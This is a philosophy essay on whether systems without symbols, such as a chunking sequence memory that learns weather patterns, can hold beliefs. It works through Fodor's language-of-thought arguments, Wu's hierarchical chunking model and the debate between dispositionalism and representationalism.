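# Whether systems without symbolic representations can hold beliefs

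## What a belief is, and what it means to lack symbols

Many animals and some machines learn which perceptions tend to follow one another. An animal that has often experienced a dark sky, then wind, then rain may store the three as a group, so that a dark sky and wind later make it recall rain. A machine with sensors and a sequence memory, which stores such groups, can do the same. Neither has to store the sentence "it will rain" or anything structured like a sentence. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether such an animal or machine believes that it will rain, and they could do so even if they agreed on everything it does, because they have different ideas of what a belief is.

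### Beliefs and propositions

To believe something, in the philosophical sense, is to take it to be true. In everyday use, "I believe" can also signal faith or hesitation, according to the entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The philosophical sense involves neither, and it doesn't require reflection. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the belief that we have heads and the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk. An animal might likewise believe that rain is coming without reflecting on it.

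Belief is one of the mental states that philosophers call propositional attitudes, in which a subject takes some attitude to a proposition. A farmer may believe, hope or fear that it will rain, and these are three attitudes to one proposition. Belief differs from hope and desire in what philosophers call direction of fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is supposed to conform to the world, while a desire is for the world to conform to it. If the day stays dry, the farmer's belief was false, but the hope was only disappointed. Beliefs and desires together produce action, so someone who believes that rain is coming and wants to stay dry will usually take an umbrella.

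A proposition is what a that-clause expresses, and it can be true or false. If Galileo said "la terra si muove" and an English speaker said "the earth moves", they would express the same proposition and share a belief. The proposition is distinct from both sentences, so it isn't obvious that a believer needs any sentence.

An animal that recalls rain does not necessarily believe that it will rain. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) distinguishes the content of a whole proposition, such as that it is raining here now, from the content of a concept, such as *dog* or *green*, which can only be part of a proposition. *Rain* on its own is neither true nor false. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) makes a similar point about AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system, it could represent "kill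 humans" or "don't kill humans". The system might hold even a complete proposition as a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. Similarly, the animal's recall of rain could be an expectation, a wish or a mere association, as when "salt" makes people think of pepper. Anyone who credits the animal with a belief needs a reason to read the recall as an expectation.

On one of the two standard accounts of propositions, a proposition has parts, arranged much as the words of a sentence are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) gives the example "Jason loves Patty", which expresses a proposition made up of Jason, the loving relation and Patty, in the arrangement [j[L[p]]]. The parts need not match the words exactly. The philosopher Mark Crimmins thinks that "it's raining" expresses a proposition that includes a place, although no word in the sentence names one.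 By that reasoning, the proposition that it will rain contains at least raining, a later time and a place.

On the other account a proposition is a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a way things could have been. The proposition that it will rain is then

{w : in w, it rains here soon}

or, equivalently, a function that assigns "true" to every world in the set and "false" to every other. This set has no part that corresponds to the word "rain". To believe the proposition is, roughly, to rule out the worlds outside the set. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defends this account partly because it copes well with half-formed beliefs. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" with little idea of what doctors do can rule out some of the possibilities in which Daddy is not a doctor, but not all of them, and Stalnaker would say that the child half believes it. An animal could half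 believe that it will rain in just this way.

The standard objection to the second account is that sets of worlds are too coarse. Every mathematical truth holds in every possible world, so on this account there is only one mathematical truth to believe, and anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that there is no greatest natural number. Stalnaker replies that mathematical beliefs are about sentences, so people believe that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth. Few philosophers have followed him, and the reply doesn't work for a creature that has no sentences. But the objection is strongest for necessary truths. That it will rain this afternoon is not a necessary truth, so the second account is a serious option for beliefs about the weather.

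Even if propositions have sentence-like structure, the state of believing one need not. Jerry Fodor, the best-known defender of sentence-like thought, explicitly separated the two claims in passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. He wrote that practically everyone agrees that what people believe is in some way complex. He thought the distinctive claim was the further one, that the mental state itself is complex.

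### Symbols, representations and language

Loosely, a symbol is anything that stands for something else. The dispute about belief concerns a stricter sense, in which a symbol is a discrete item inside a system that can recombine with others. The system processes each symbol according to the structure of the combination it belongs to.

A picture is an example of a representation without discrete parts. The entry on the language of thought in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares the phrase "a red dog" with a painting of a red dog, both of which represent a red dog. Deleting "red" from the phrase leaves "a dog", but the red is harder to remove from the painting because the same patch of paint supplies both the colour and the shape. The entry also illustrates how discrete parts can be recombined. "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" differ in meaning because they arrange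 the same parts differently.

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, a 1988 paper by Fodor and Pylyshyn that defends the symbolic view of the mind, illustrates processing by structure with a machine that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, the machine writes P. Because the rule depends only on form, it takes the machine from "A&B" to "A" and from "(A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F)" to "(A∨B∨C)". This single rule covers indefinitely many expressions, including ones the machine has never handled.

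Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this machine with a network of nodes in which exciting the node labelled "A&B" excites the node labelled "A". To an onlooker, the network seems to have drawn the same inference. But the "A&B" node doesn't contain the "A" node as a part. They are joined only by a causal link, which a designer could as easily have run to a node labelled "C". The labels can mislead, because the label "A&B" has meaningful parts and the node doesn't. Swapping the labels around wouldn't change how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the machine's tape changes how the machine behaves. Likewise, an observer who writes "dark sky, wind, rain" beside one of the animal's stored groups has supplied the words, and nothing in the group need work as a word does.

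Representation is a broader notion. A representation is an inner state that stands for how things are and can be wrong about it. Martínez treats the possibility of error as a constraint on any theory of representation, and gives the example of scrub jays misled about where food is hidden. On a crude theory, a state represents whatever causes it, so no state could be false. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red bulb both cause some state, the state means "red wall, or white wall under a red bulb". Likewise, the animal's recall would stand for the dark sky and wind that caused it, and never for rain that fails to arrive. Most current theories therefore also appeal to function, meaning what the state is for and what uses it. The rings of a tree match its age, but nothing in the tree uses them, so they represent nothing to the tree.

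With these definitions, we can distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that a system has no language, that it has no symbols, and that it has no representations.

Chimpanzees don't speak a language, but they might still have inner symbols, since a language of thought, if there is one, need not be a language that anyone speaks. *Language of thought* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentions chimpanzees as creatures whose brains could encode such a language.

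Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of a system with representations but no symbols is a network model of how people see the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. The model has units for the visual features of each orientation. Units for the same orientation excite one another and inhibit units for the other, so the network settles into one reading of the drawing. Its states stand for features of the cube, but they don't combine into anything like a sentence. Fodor and Pylyshyn criticize such networks because their representations lack structure, but they insist that the networks do have representations. They think that talk of "sub-symbolic" processes misleads people into thinking there are none.

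Catching a ball can be done without representing where the ball will land. A fielder could estimate the ball's position and acceleration, compute the landing point and run there. But it also works to run in such a way that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, and then no inner state has to stand for the landing point. (The fielder has plenty of other representations, of course. It is this method of catching that does without them. A river pebble has none whatever.)

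Philosophers disagree about how simple a system can be and still represent something. Chalmers finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as being 60 degrees, while stricter theorists count something as a representation only if it helps explain what the system does.

Symbols are one kind of representation, so a system without representations has no symbols. A system can have representations without having symbols, though, as the Necker cube network shows, and a system without a spoken language may or may not have either. We need a further premise about what belief requires to conclude that a system has no beliefs because it lacks representations, symbols or a spoken language.

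### Standing beliefs and degrees of belief

People keep most of their beliefs while thinking about something else. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call such a belief standing, or dispositional, and call it occurrent when the person has it in mind. Chalmers suggests that in an artificial neural network, the connection weights would encode the standing attitudes and the momentary activity of the units would encode the occurrent ones.

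In the rain example, this gives two candidates for belief, with different contents. The stored group lasts through weeks of clear weather, so if it is a belief, it is the standing belief that rain tends to follow a dark sky and wind. The recall happens on one afternoon, so if it is a belief, it is the occurrent belief that it will rain. A philosopher could accept either candidate and reject the other. People also have tacit beliefs, which they have never stored. For example, most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, although few have ever considered the question.

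Beliefs also vary in strength. To believe a proposition fully is to take it to be true. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The usual way to determine the number is by betting. Suppose a woman thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed. She should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed, so her degree of belief that it is open is 0.75.

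A well-known case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that full belief is not just a high enough degree of belief. A man holding one ticket in a large, fair lottery may be 0.9999 confident that it will lose and still regard the matter as open, yet fully believe, with rather less confidence, that his son is at school. If both attitudes are reasonable, no threshold of confidence marks where belief begins. So even if the animal's memory assigned a very high probability to rain, that alone would not show that the animal fully believes it will rain.

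### Four views of what belief requires

Eliminativists, such as the philosopher Paul Churchland, think that nobody has beliefs, humans included. Among philosophers who think that there are beliefs, four views of what a believer needs matter most for systems without symbols:

- For Fodor, a believer needs an inner sentence, composed of symbols, that plays the right part in reasoning and action.
- Donald Davidson argued that only a creature with a language can have beliefs.
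- According to Gilbert Ryle, Daniel Dennett and Eric Schwitzgebel, whose accounts differ in detail, to believe something is to show a certain pattern of behaviour and reaction, whatever inner structure produces it.
- Fred Dretske thought that a believer needs inner representations that guide what it does, but that these need not be symbols.

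## How a memory of grouped perceptions works

The four views give different verdicts on the same kind of system, and it is easier to see why if we have one whose workings we can count out in full. Suppose a machine on a hillside registers three things each day: whether the morning sky is dark or light, whether the air at noon is windy or calm, and whether rain or sun follows. After a hundred days its memory holds these sequences:

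| Sequence | Days |
|---|---|
| dark, wind, rain | 30 |
| dark, wind, sun | 10 |
| dark, calm, sun | 20 |
| light, calm, sun | 40 |

The words in the table are for the reader; the machine needs only a distinct state for each kind of reading. An animal could have much the same history. A designer could enter the four sequences into the memory by hand, but a system can also build them from a stream of single percepts. How it builds them is relevant to whether the stored groups are symbols.

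### Learning chunks from a stream

Psychologists use the word "chunking" for the grouping of items that often occur together. People who have to repeat a string like DFJKJKDFDF tend to remember it as a run of DFs and JKs. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, a doctoral thesis in cognitive science, turns chunking into an explicit procedure called the hierarchical chunking model. The model starts with single percepts as its only chunks and then works in rounds:

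1. Go through the stream from the beginning, at each point taking the longest stored chunk that matches what comes next. This is called parsing.
2. Count how often each chunk occurred, and how often each chunk came directly after each other chunk.
3. Test each pair of neighbours for independence, that is, for whether they occur together about as often as chance would predict.
4. Among the pairs that fail the test, join the most frequent one into a new chunk, and parse the stream again.

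In the first step, the model takes the longest stored chunk that matches. In one of Wu's examples, the stored chunks are 0, 1, 21, 211, 12 and 2112, and the stream is 010021002112000. The model parses it as 0, 1, 0, 0, 21, 0, 0, 2112, 0, 0, 0, taking 2112 as one unit although 21 and 211 would also have matched.

The test in the third step keeps the model from joining two items just because both are common. Byte-pair encoding, a method for compressing text, instead joins whichever pair is most frequent. On the hillside, if the days ran together without a break, sun would often come just before the next morning's light sky, but the model would not join them for that reason alone.

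To apply the procedure to the hundred days, let an empty reading mark each night, as Wu's model allows. The stream then has 400 items: 100 empty, 60 dark, 40 light, 40 wind, 60 calm, 30 rain and 70 sun. If neighbours were independent, the expected number of times that calm would precede sun is 60 × 70 / 400, or 10.5. The actual number is 60. Wu's test adds up

(observed − expected)² / expected

over the four possible cases (calm then sun, calm then something else, something else then sun, neither). The total here is about 333, and anything above 3.84 counts as dependence at the usual 5 per cent level. So calm and sun become a chunk, and the parse begins again with 340 units instead of 400. Six rounds use up everything there is to join:

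| Round | Units joined | Times together | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | calm + sun | 60 | 10.5 |
| 2 | dark + wind | 40 | 7.1 |
| 3 | light + calm-sun | 40 | 8.0 |
| 4 | dark-wind + rain | 30 | 4.6 |
| 5 | dark + calm-sun | 20 | 1.7 |
| 6 | dark-wind + sun | 10 | 0.5 |

Rounds 2 and 3 tie, and their order makes no difference. The model finds the four sequences in the first table, with the right counts. The rarest comes last because at the start wind precedes sun 10 times when chance predicts 7, which is too small a difference to count as a connection. The difference stands out only after the model has accounted for the more common sequences.

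The worked example uses the idealized version of the model, which goes back over the whole stream in every round, and it leaves out forgetting. Wu also describes an online version that learns as the stream arrives. Its counts decay a little at each step, and it deletes chunks whose counts fall too low, so a machine using this version would gradually forget a weather pattern that had stopped occurring.

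Wu uses the term "belief set" for the stored chunks that the model uses to parse sequences, such as 21 and 2112. The name alone doesn't show that the model has beliefs. Like the word *rain*, these chunks are neither true nor false. Someone who thinks that the machine believes something about the weather has to say which proposition the chunk dark-wind-rain expresses. It might express that rain tends to follow a dark sky and wind, that it did so on thirty days, or no proposition at all.

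The procedure also assumes that percepts arrive already sorted into kinds. The machine has to register this morning's sky as the same item as last Tuesday's before it can count anything. But the items don't have to be like words. Wu ran the model on a short animation of a squid, ten frames of 25 by 25 pixels shown a hundred times, with each colour coded as a number. The chunks it learned included a tentacle moving and a bubble rising.

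### The learning guarantee and the comparison with people

Wu proves that, under certain conditions, the idealized model recovers exactly the chunks that produced a stream. In the proof, a source builds up a stock of chunks. It starts with single items and makes each new chunk by joining the pair in its stock with the highest probability of occurring together. It then produces a stream by drawing chunks from the stock, each with a fixed probability. It never puts two chunks side by side if their combination is in the stock.

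The argument is by induction. The learner and the source start with the same single items. Suppose that after some number of rounds they have the same chunks. As the stream grows without limit, the learner's observed frequencies approach the source's true probabilities. The source made its next chunk from the most probable pair, and the learner does the same, so they add the same chunk. The process ends when no dependence between neighbours remains, and by then the learner and the source have identical sets of chunks.

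The guarantee applies only to an endless stream from a source whose probabilities never change, whereas the probabilities of real weather change with the seasons. It also does not extend to the online version. Wu acknowledges that a stream may have a different kind of structure, such as a sequence in which each number is a multiple of the one before. A person could spot that rule, but the chunking model would only keep adding chunks.

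Wu tested the chunking model on streams of up to 3,000 items, generated from random hierarchies of chunks, and compared it with a small recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one item to the next. Both came closer to the true distribution as the streams grew longer, but the chunking model did so faster, and its lead was larger for deeper hierarchies. The test favoured the chunking model, because the streams came from the kind of source it assumes and the network processed each stream only once.

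In the comparison with people, 47 participants pressed a key for each cue on a screen. The cues came either as the group ABC or as a single D, in random order and without pauses. Someone who has learned the group can anticipate B and C as soon as A appears, and press faster. Reaction times showed that the participants did this in longer and longer runs as they practised. The chunking model also began forming longer chunks early, whereas the recurrent network did not begin until after about 300 cues. The chunking model's probabilities for each cue predicted the participants' reaction times better than the network's did.

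I think this is decent evidence that people do something like chunking when they learn sequences. It is weaker evidence about which chunks they form, because Wu has to infer the boundaries from changes in speed and acknowledges that we can't tell from reaction times alone when a participant formed a chunk.

A separate experiment in the thesis makes it harder to infer beliefs from chunks. All the participants saw cues in which some transitions were very likely (A led to B nine times in ten) but no group was fixed. Wu told some of them to be as fast as possible and others to be as accurate as possible. Those told to be fast chunked more and made more mistakes. So how much people chunk depends partly on what they are rewarded for, even when the evidence is the same. We ordinarily expect a belief to depend only on evidence, although people's beliefs often don't.

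### Recall from a cue

A computer normally fetches an item from memory by its address, the place where it is stored. In a content-addressed memory, part of the item itself does the job of the address. A simple rule for the hillside machine would be:

1. Find every stored sequence that fits the cue.
2. Add up the days for each way of completing it.
3. Recall the completion with the largest total.

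The share of cases that favour a completion x, given a cue q, is then

share(x given q) = days with both q and x / days with q.

The cue dark-wind fits 40 days, of which 30 ended in rain and 10 in sun, so the machine recalls rain. Dark alone fits 60 days, 30 with rain and 30 with sun, so the rule gives a tie. The rule also works backwards. Given rain, the machine recalls dark-wind, which came before rain on all 30 rainy days. It can also fill in a missing middle. Given a dark morning and a sunny afternoon, it recalls calm, because 20 such days were calm and 10 were windy. Whether a share like 30 in 40 is also a degree of belief is a separate question, taken up later.

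This is recall by association. The memory retrieves rain because rain occurred with the cue, and the meaning of the items plays no part. If a trumpet had sounded before rain on thirty days and before sun on ten, the sound of the trumpet would retrieve rain just as readily.

The third step could work without always choosing the most likely completion, as it does when Wu simulates people recalling a list. The model starts from the first item, draws at random a chunk that begins with that item, and then moves on to further chunks according to how often they followed, until the list is long enough. If the hillside machine drew at random in proportion to its counts, it would recall rain on three out of four dark and windy mornings, on average, and sun on the rest. Its stored counts would be the same, but it would sometimes switch from rain to sun with no new evidence, which a settled expectation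 of rain wouldn't do. So what the machine expects, if it expects anything, depends on the recall rule as well as on what it has stored.

A cue that the machine has never received, such as a light sky with wind, matches no stored sequence, so the rule as stated returns nothing. A designer could have the machine drop part of the cue and try again, but the result would depend on which part it dropped, because wind alone favours rain (30 of 40) and a light sky alone favours sun (40 of 40).

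Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024), in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, arrange chunks in a tree, with all chunks that share a beginning on one branch, so the search need not run through the whole store. From the root, the machine would go to dark, then to wind, and there find rain and sun. The number of steps depends on the depth of the tree, whereas with a plain list it would depend on the number of chunks. Phones use trees like this to complete words as people type. Wu predicts from this arrangement that a longer cue should help people recall a long memory faster and more accurately than a shorter one. In the weather example, too, adding wind to dark turns a tie into a clear result.

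The memory can also be a network instead of a list or tree of chunks. In *The brain as a probabilistic transducer*, Halpern and Lotem (2021) propose one made of nodes and one-way links, each with a weight that changes with experience. Each node and link is a simple device that receives a signal, changes its state and passes on a signal, with set probabilities for each outcome. When these devices are chained, the chance of a final signal is the sum of the chances of all the routes to it. For example, the chance of going from dark to wind is 40/60 and from wind to rain is 30/40, so the route through wind has a chance of 1/2. The route through calm never leads to rain, so the total chance of rain after dark is 1/2, the same as the 30 days in 60 that the list gives.

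In this network, too, storage depends on repetition. At first, an input counts as meaningful if it recurs often enough. Halpern and Lotem acknowledge that some rare inputs also matter. Most animals would do badly if they had to meet a predator thirty times before remembering it. Their network also sends signals to the muscles, whereas the hillside machine has so far only recalled things. For views that tie belief to action, it will matter whether recalling rain makes the machine close a hatch.

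### What the memory can do and what it lacks

Prediction and completion follow from the recall rule. The memory also reuses parts. Calm-sun, which the machine learned first, went into both light-calm-sun and dark-calm-sun, so the machine did not have to learn the ending twice. Wu tested this reuse by moving a trained model to a new source. The trained model did better at first than a fresh one where the new source's chunks overlapped with the old ones, and worse where they conflicted. On the text of *The Hunger Games*, the model learned letters, then common prefixes and suffixes, then words, and then phrases such as "in the school".

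As described, though, the memory has no equivalent of "not". After a light, calm morning, the machine recalls sun and doesn't recall rain. But it also doesn't recall rain after a light, windy morning, about which it has no information. A person with the same history would be confident that it won't rain after the calm morning, and would have no idea after the windy one. The counts do differ, since rain followed none of the 40 light, calm mornings and there were no light, windy mornings to count. But no item in the memory stands for the absence of rain, so the machine can't recall that absence.

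The store also has nothing that stands for "all." All 40 light mornings in the store were followed by sun, but the store has no separate item for the generalization that light mornings always are. If the machine had seen only one light morning, followed by sun, the share would be 1 out of 1 and the recall would be the same.

The machine comes closer to handling "if". A machine that recalls rain whenever it detects dark and wind acts rather like someone who accepts that if it is dark and windy, it will rain. But that person can also consider the conditional on a bright day, doubt it, or infer from the absence of rain that it is not both dark and windy. The machine can use the connection only to go from a cue to its completion.

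The memory also produces no answer to a question unless a cue corresponds to it. The store contains 70 sunny days and 30 wet ones, so an engineer could read off that sunny days are more common. But no percept on the hillside amounts to the question of which is more common, and the recall rule compares the two totals only when they complete the same cue.

A designer could add parts to do any of this. They are left out here to give an example of a useful memory that only slightly resembles language.

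### Whether a chunk is a symbol

Wu thinks chunks may explain where symbols come from. Classical AI programs manipulated symbols that a programmer had chosen in advance, and could not explain how a mind acquires its own. Chunking produces discrete units from experience, which are then used to build other units. If these units are symbols, the hillside machine is not an example of a system without symbols.

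A chunk in Wu's model is certainly discrete, as the stricter sense of "symbol" requires. It has its own entry and count, and one could delete it without changing the rest. It can recombine, at least by being placed next to other chunks. Whether it stands for anything depends on how the machine uses it, but we can grant that the item for rain stands for rain.

That leaves processing by structure, which I think the memory only just achieves. When the memory is a list, the chunk dark-wind-rain contains separate items for dark, wind and rain. The matching rule checks them in order, so wind followed by dark would not match. A single rule, which takes the beginning of a chunk and supplies the rest, applies to every chunk in the store, including any the machine learns later. In these respects the memory resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine, which writes P whenever it finds P&Q.

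But the only structure this rule responds to is order, which conveys only what came first. In "Louise called Abdel", the word order shows who did the calling. No item in dark-wind-rain has a role like that, either as the thing described or as what is said of it, and no item changes the meaning of the others as "not" changes the meaning of a sentence. The machine also forms chunks only from neighbours it has met, so it may store dark-wind-rain without being able to form rain-wind-dark. People who can think that Louise called Abdel can generally also think that Abdel called Louise. Philosophers call this systematicity, and the argument that thought is sentence-like relies heavily on it.

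The answer also depends on how the memory is built. Suppose a network has one node for the whole group, with links to it from the nodes for dark and wind and a link from it to the node for rain. This network gives the same recall as the list, but it is the kind that Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted with their machine, because the node for the group does not contain the node for rain. Wu's theory describes the procedure and leaves open what carries it out. Engineers working with Wu have got a chip made of artificial spiking neurons to learn chunks too. So knowing that a system stores chunks does not settle whether it has symbols, even in the weak sense. The rest of the argument treats the hillside machine as the network version, where the case for symbols is weakest.

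A similar caution applies to chunks that researchers find inside large neural networks. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) describes a dictionary of 2,000 recurring patterns, learned from the internal activity of the language model LLaMA-3 as it processed sentences from Jane Austen's *Emma*. The paper treats the patterns as "symbolic categorical variables", each either present or absent at a given moment. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) averages activity over the occurrences of a particular word, such as "cheese", to find the activity that recurs with it. Such methods give researchers a discrete label for a pattern, but showing that the network itself handles the pattern as a unit takes more evidence, and showing that it combines such units by their structure takes still more.

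### What changes when the model learns variables

Wu and colleagues extended the chunking model so that it also learns variables, which are single items that each stand for any one of several chunks. The model forms a variable when different chunks occur in the same context. For example, if ABC and DC both occur after A and before ED, the model can introduce a variable V that covers ABC and DC, and store the pattern A-V-ED. It also tracks how often V takes each value. Since chunks can contain variables, and further variables can stand for those chunks, the patterns can become more abstract layer by layer.

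On the hillside, dark-wind-sun and dark-calm-sun share their first and last items, so wind and calm are candidate values of a variable, V. The sequence dark-V-sun would cover 30 days, with wind as the value on a third of them. The model would not form this variable at the outset, because it uses only neighbours with a significant connection, and wind precedes sun hardly more often than expected by chance. It would form the variable after some more days of wind followed by sun.

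With such a variable, the memory would gain a limited kind of "or", since V is present when there is wind or calm. It could also generalize beyond its experience. If the model then stored a pattern with V between light and sun, light-wind-sun would fit that pattern, although no such day has ever occurred. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect. The more layers of abstraction a model had learned, the higher the probability it gave to sequences that were new to it.

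They also compared the model with 112 people who had to memorize sequences of twelve colours. For forty trials, a control group saw one fixed sequence, BADF DCBF FEDB, with each letter standing for a colour. The other group saw BXDF DXBF FXDB, where the colour at each X varied among A, C and E. Both groups then learned new sequences of the form DXBF FXDB BXFD. The group that had trained with varying colours recalled the new sequences faster. The model's probabilities for the sequences correlated with how long people took, at 0.86 in training and 0.7 on the new sequences.

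This supports the claim that people learn a slot with varying contents and apply it to new sequences. It is less clear that the model needs variables to match them, because the original chunking model, which has none, also did better on the new sequences after training with the varying colours. It may have been helped by the fact that two of the three groups of four in the new sequences had appeared in training, one place further along. A model that learned only which single colour follows which showed no such benefit, and neither did the language models tested (GPT-2 and versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, all now old).

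Variables bring chunks closer to symbols. An ordinary item matches only itself, while a variable matches anything on its list, so the parser must treat the two kinds of item differently. But the list contains only chunks that have already occurred in the model's input, whereas the *x* of algebra can stand for any number. The matching rule also doesn't require a variable that occurs twice in a pattern to take the same value both times, as *x* must in *x* + *x*.

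People can recognize a pattern of repeated items even when the items themselves change. Wu cites a study in which seven-month-old infants heard short sequences of the form ABA and could then tell new ones of the same form, such as KTK, from ones like DDF. In Wu's own experiment, adults memorized sequences of two colours in a fixed arrangement, and remembered the same arrangement better when it came back in different colours. Wu's model can reproduce this, but only because it learns from sequences in which Xs and Ys have already replaced the colours, so it doesn't have to detect which items are the same.

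The extended model has other limits, which its designers acknowledge. It can place a variable only between two chunks, never at the start or end of a sequence. It also cannot capture a pattern in which the distance between two chunks varies. So even with variables, the hillside machine could not store the pattern of a dark sky followed by rain if the number of readings in between varied.

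## The view that belief needs sentence-like structure in the mind

On a dark, windy morning, the hillside machine recalls rain because activity in some of its nodes excites another. Fodor would have denied that this amounts to believing it will rain. In his view, a creature believes that it will rain only if it has an inner sentence with that meaning and uses it in a certain way, and the machine's node for the group dark-wind-rain isn't a sentence.

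### The language of thought and the science of belief

Fodor called the system of inner sentences the language of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the hypothesis as the claim that the brain contains representations that combine by grammatical rules, and that thinking consists of operations that depend only on the grammatical form of the combinations. Philosophers usually write inner expressions in capitals. Someone who thinks TIGERS HAVE STRIPES and then TIGERS ARE ORANGE uses TIGERS in both thoughts, which is why both are about the same animals.

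Having the inner sentence is not enough for belief, because a farmer who only hopes for rain has it too. Defenders of the view often picture a "belief box" and a "desire box". A farmer with IT WILL RAIN in the belief box brings in the washing, while a farmer with it only in the desire box leaves the washing out and looks at the sky. The boxes represent different ways of using a sentence, not places in the brain. The picture explains why people can hope, doubt or fear whatever they can believe.

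According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor originally argued in 1975 that the only plausible psychological theories of the day presupposed sentence-like representations. That argument has lost its force because there are now plausible theories based on network models. The later arguments start from features of thought itself.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a newer version of the view. They agree that beliefs are relations to structured representations, and they leave cognitive science to discover what the relation is by finding the laws that govern how people acquire, store and change beliefs. Philosophers call this approach psychofunctionalism. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Science of Belief*, compare it to finding out what gold is. People first identified gold by its appearance, and chemists then discovered what the samples had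 in common.

One of the proposed laws is that evidence against a belief causes discomfort, which people relieve in whatever way is easiest. In a classic 1959 experiment, Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a dull knob-turning task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that $20 was a good enough reason to lie. People paid $1 had no such excuse, so lying clashed with their belief that they were good people, and they removed the clash by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

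Dispositionalists think that to believe something is just to be disposed to act, think and react in a characteristic pattern. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that this describes what people do without explaining it. In their simplest example, people asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a pack are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. If people represent the task with an inner sentence, the slower group's sentence contains negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist can say that this group has a disposition to sort slowly, but then has to explain where the disposition comes from.

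Causation raises a similar problem. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and a disposition to take an umbrella likewise needs a mental event to trigger it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that if this event is the activation of a representation, then the representation, rather than the disposition, explains the behavior.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also disagree with the dispositionalist Eric Schwitzgebel about unconsidered beliefs. Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who believes there are eight planets also believes there are fewer than 127, and doubts that there must be a yes-or-no answer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think experiments could find one, because people should, other things being equal, take longer to infer an answer than to retrieve a stored one. Schwitzgebel replies in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* that representationalism assumes too much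 about how the mind is built.

The card-sorting result is good evidence that the form in which people represent a task affects what they do. But the participants understood their instructions in words, so we can learn little from the result about creatures that have no words. The laws of belief are also a doubtful guide to such creatures. The hillside machine feels no discomfort when a dark, windy morning leads to a dry afternoon. If feeling discomfort at contrary evidence is part of what defines belief, the machine has no beliefs, but neither would an intelligent alien who took such evidence calmly. Ned Block, who helped to develop psychofunctionalism, raised this kind of worry and called it chauvinism. A better reason for excluding the machine would have to come from the structure of its states.

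### Productivity

The productivity argument starts from the number of things a person can think:

1. A person can think, and so believe, indefinitely many things, including things that nobody has thought before.
2. A person's memory is finite, so it can't hold a ready-made state for each of them.
3. The best explanation is that the mind builds thoughts from a finite stock of parts, using rules that it can apply again to the results.
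4. So thoughts, including beliefs, have parts in a rule-governed arrangement, as sentences do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* illustrates the first premise with the series "green birds fly", "giant green birds fly" and "cuddly giant green birds fly". Anyone who can think the first thought can also think the longer ones and continue the series.

On the hillside, three readings with two values each allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of day. We can treat a proposition about today as the set of kinds of day that would make it true, which gives 2⁸ = 256 propositions, including one that is always true and one that can't be true. The items active in the machine can specify the sky, the air and the afternoon's weather, or leave any of them open, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. These include "dark, windy and rainy" but leave out 229 of the propositions,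 such as "it will rain unless the air is calm".

This is a real limitation, but it doesn't show that having the missing thoughts requires sentence-like structure. A designer could add a node for each of the 256 propositions. The argument depends on there being no upper limit to the number of thoughts a person can have, but people have only finitely many in a lifetime. Its first premise is therefore about what people could think if they had unlimited time and memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn recognized that opponents might reject this idealization, and relied more on systematicity, which doesn't need it.

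### Systematicity, and whether training can produce it

The systematicity argument is about which thoughts come together:

1. Whoever can think that a is north of b can think that b is north of a.
2. This holds so regularly that it needs an explanation.
3. If people think that a is north of b by arranging the parts A, B and IS NORTH OF, they already have everything they need for the reverse thought.
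4. If each thought were instead a node of its own, a creature could easily have one without the other.
5. So thoughts, including beliefs, probably have parts that can change places.

The order of items in a sequence memory records only which came first. Suppose someone carries the machine south along a road, past a barn and then a mill, often enough for it to store barn-mill. If they also often carry it back, it will store mill-barn as well. These two sequences don't correspond to the thoughts that the barn is north of the mill and that the mill is north of the barn, because those thoughts contradict each other, while both sequences are accurate records of journeys.

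The machine isn't systematic even about the order of events, because it stores only the sequences it has encountered. A person who has only known wind to come before rain can still wonder whether rain might come before wind.

Some philosophers deny that human thought is as systematic as the first premise requires. Prinz and Clark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, claim that "concepts do not compose most of the time". In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) defends the premise and argues that anyone who wants to replace the language of thought with networks has to explain why it is true.

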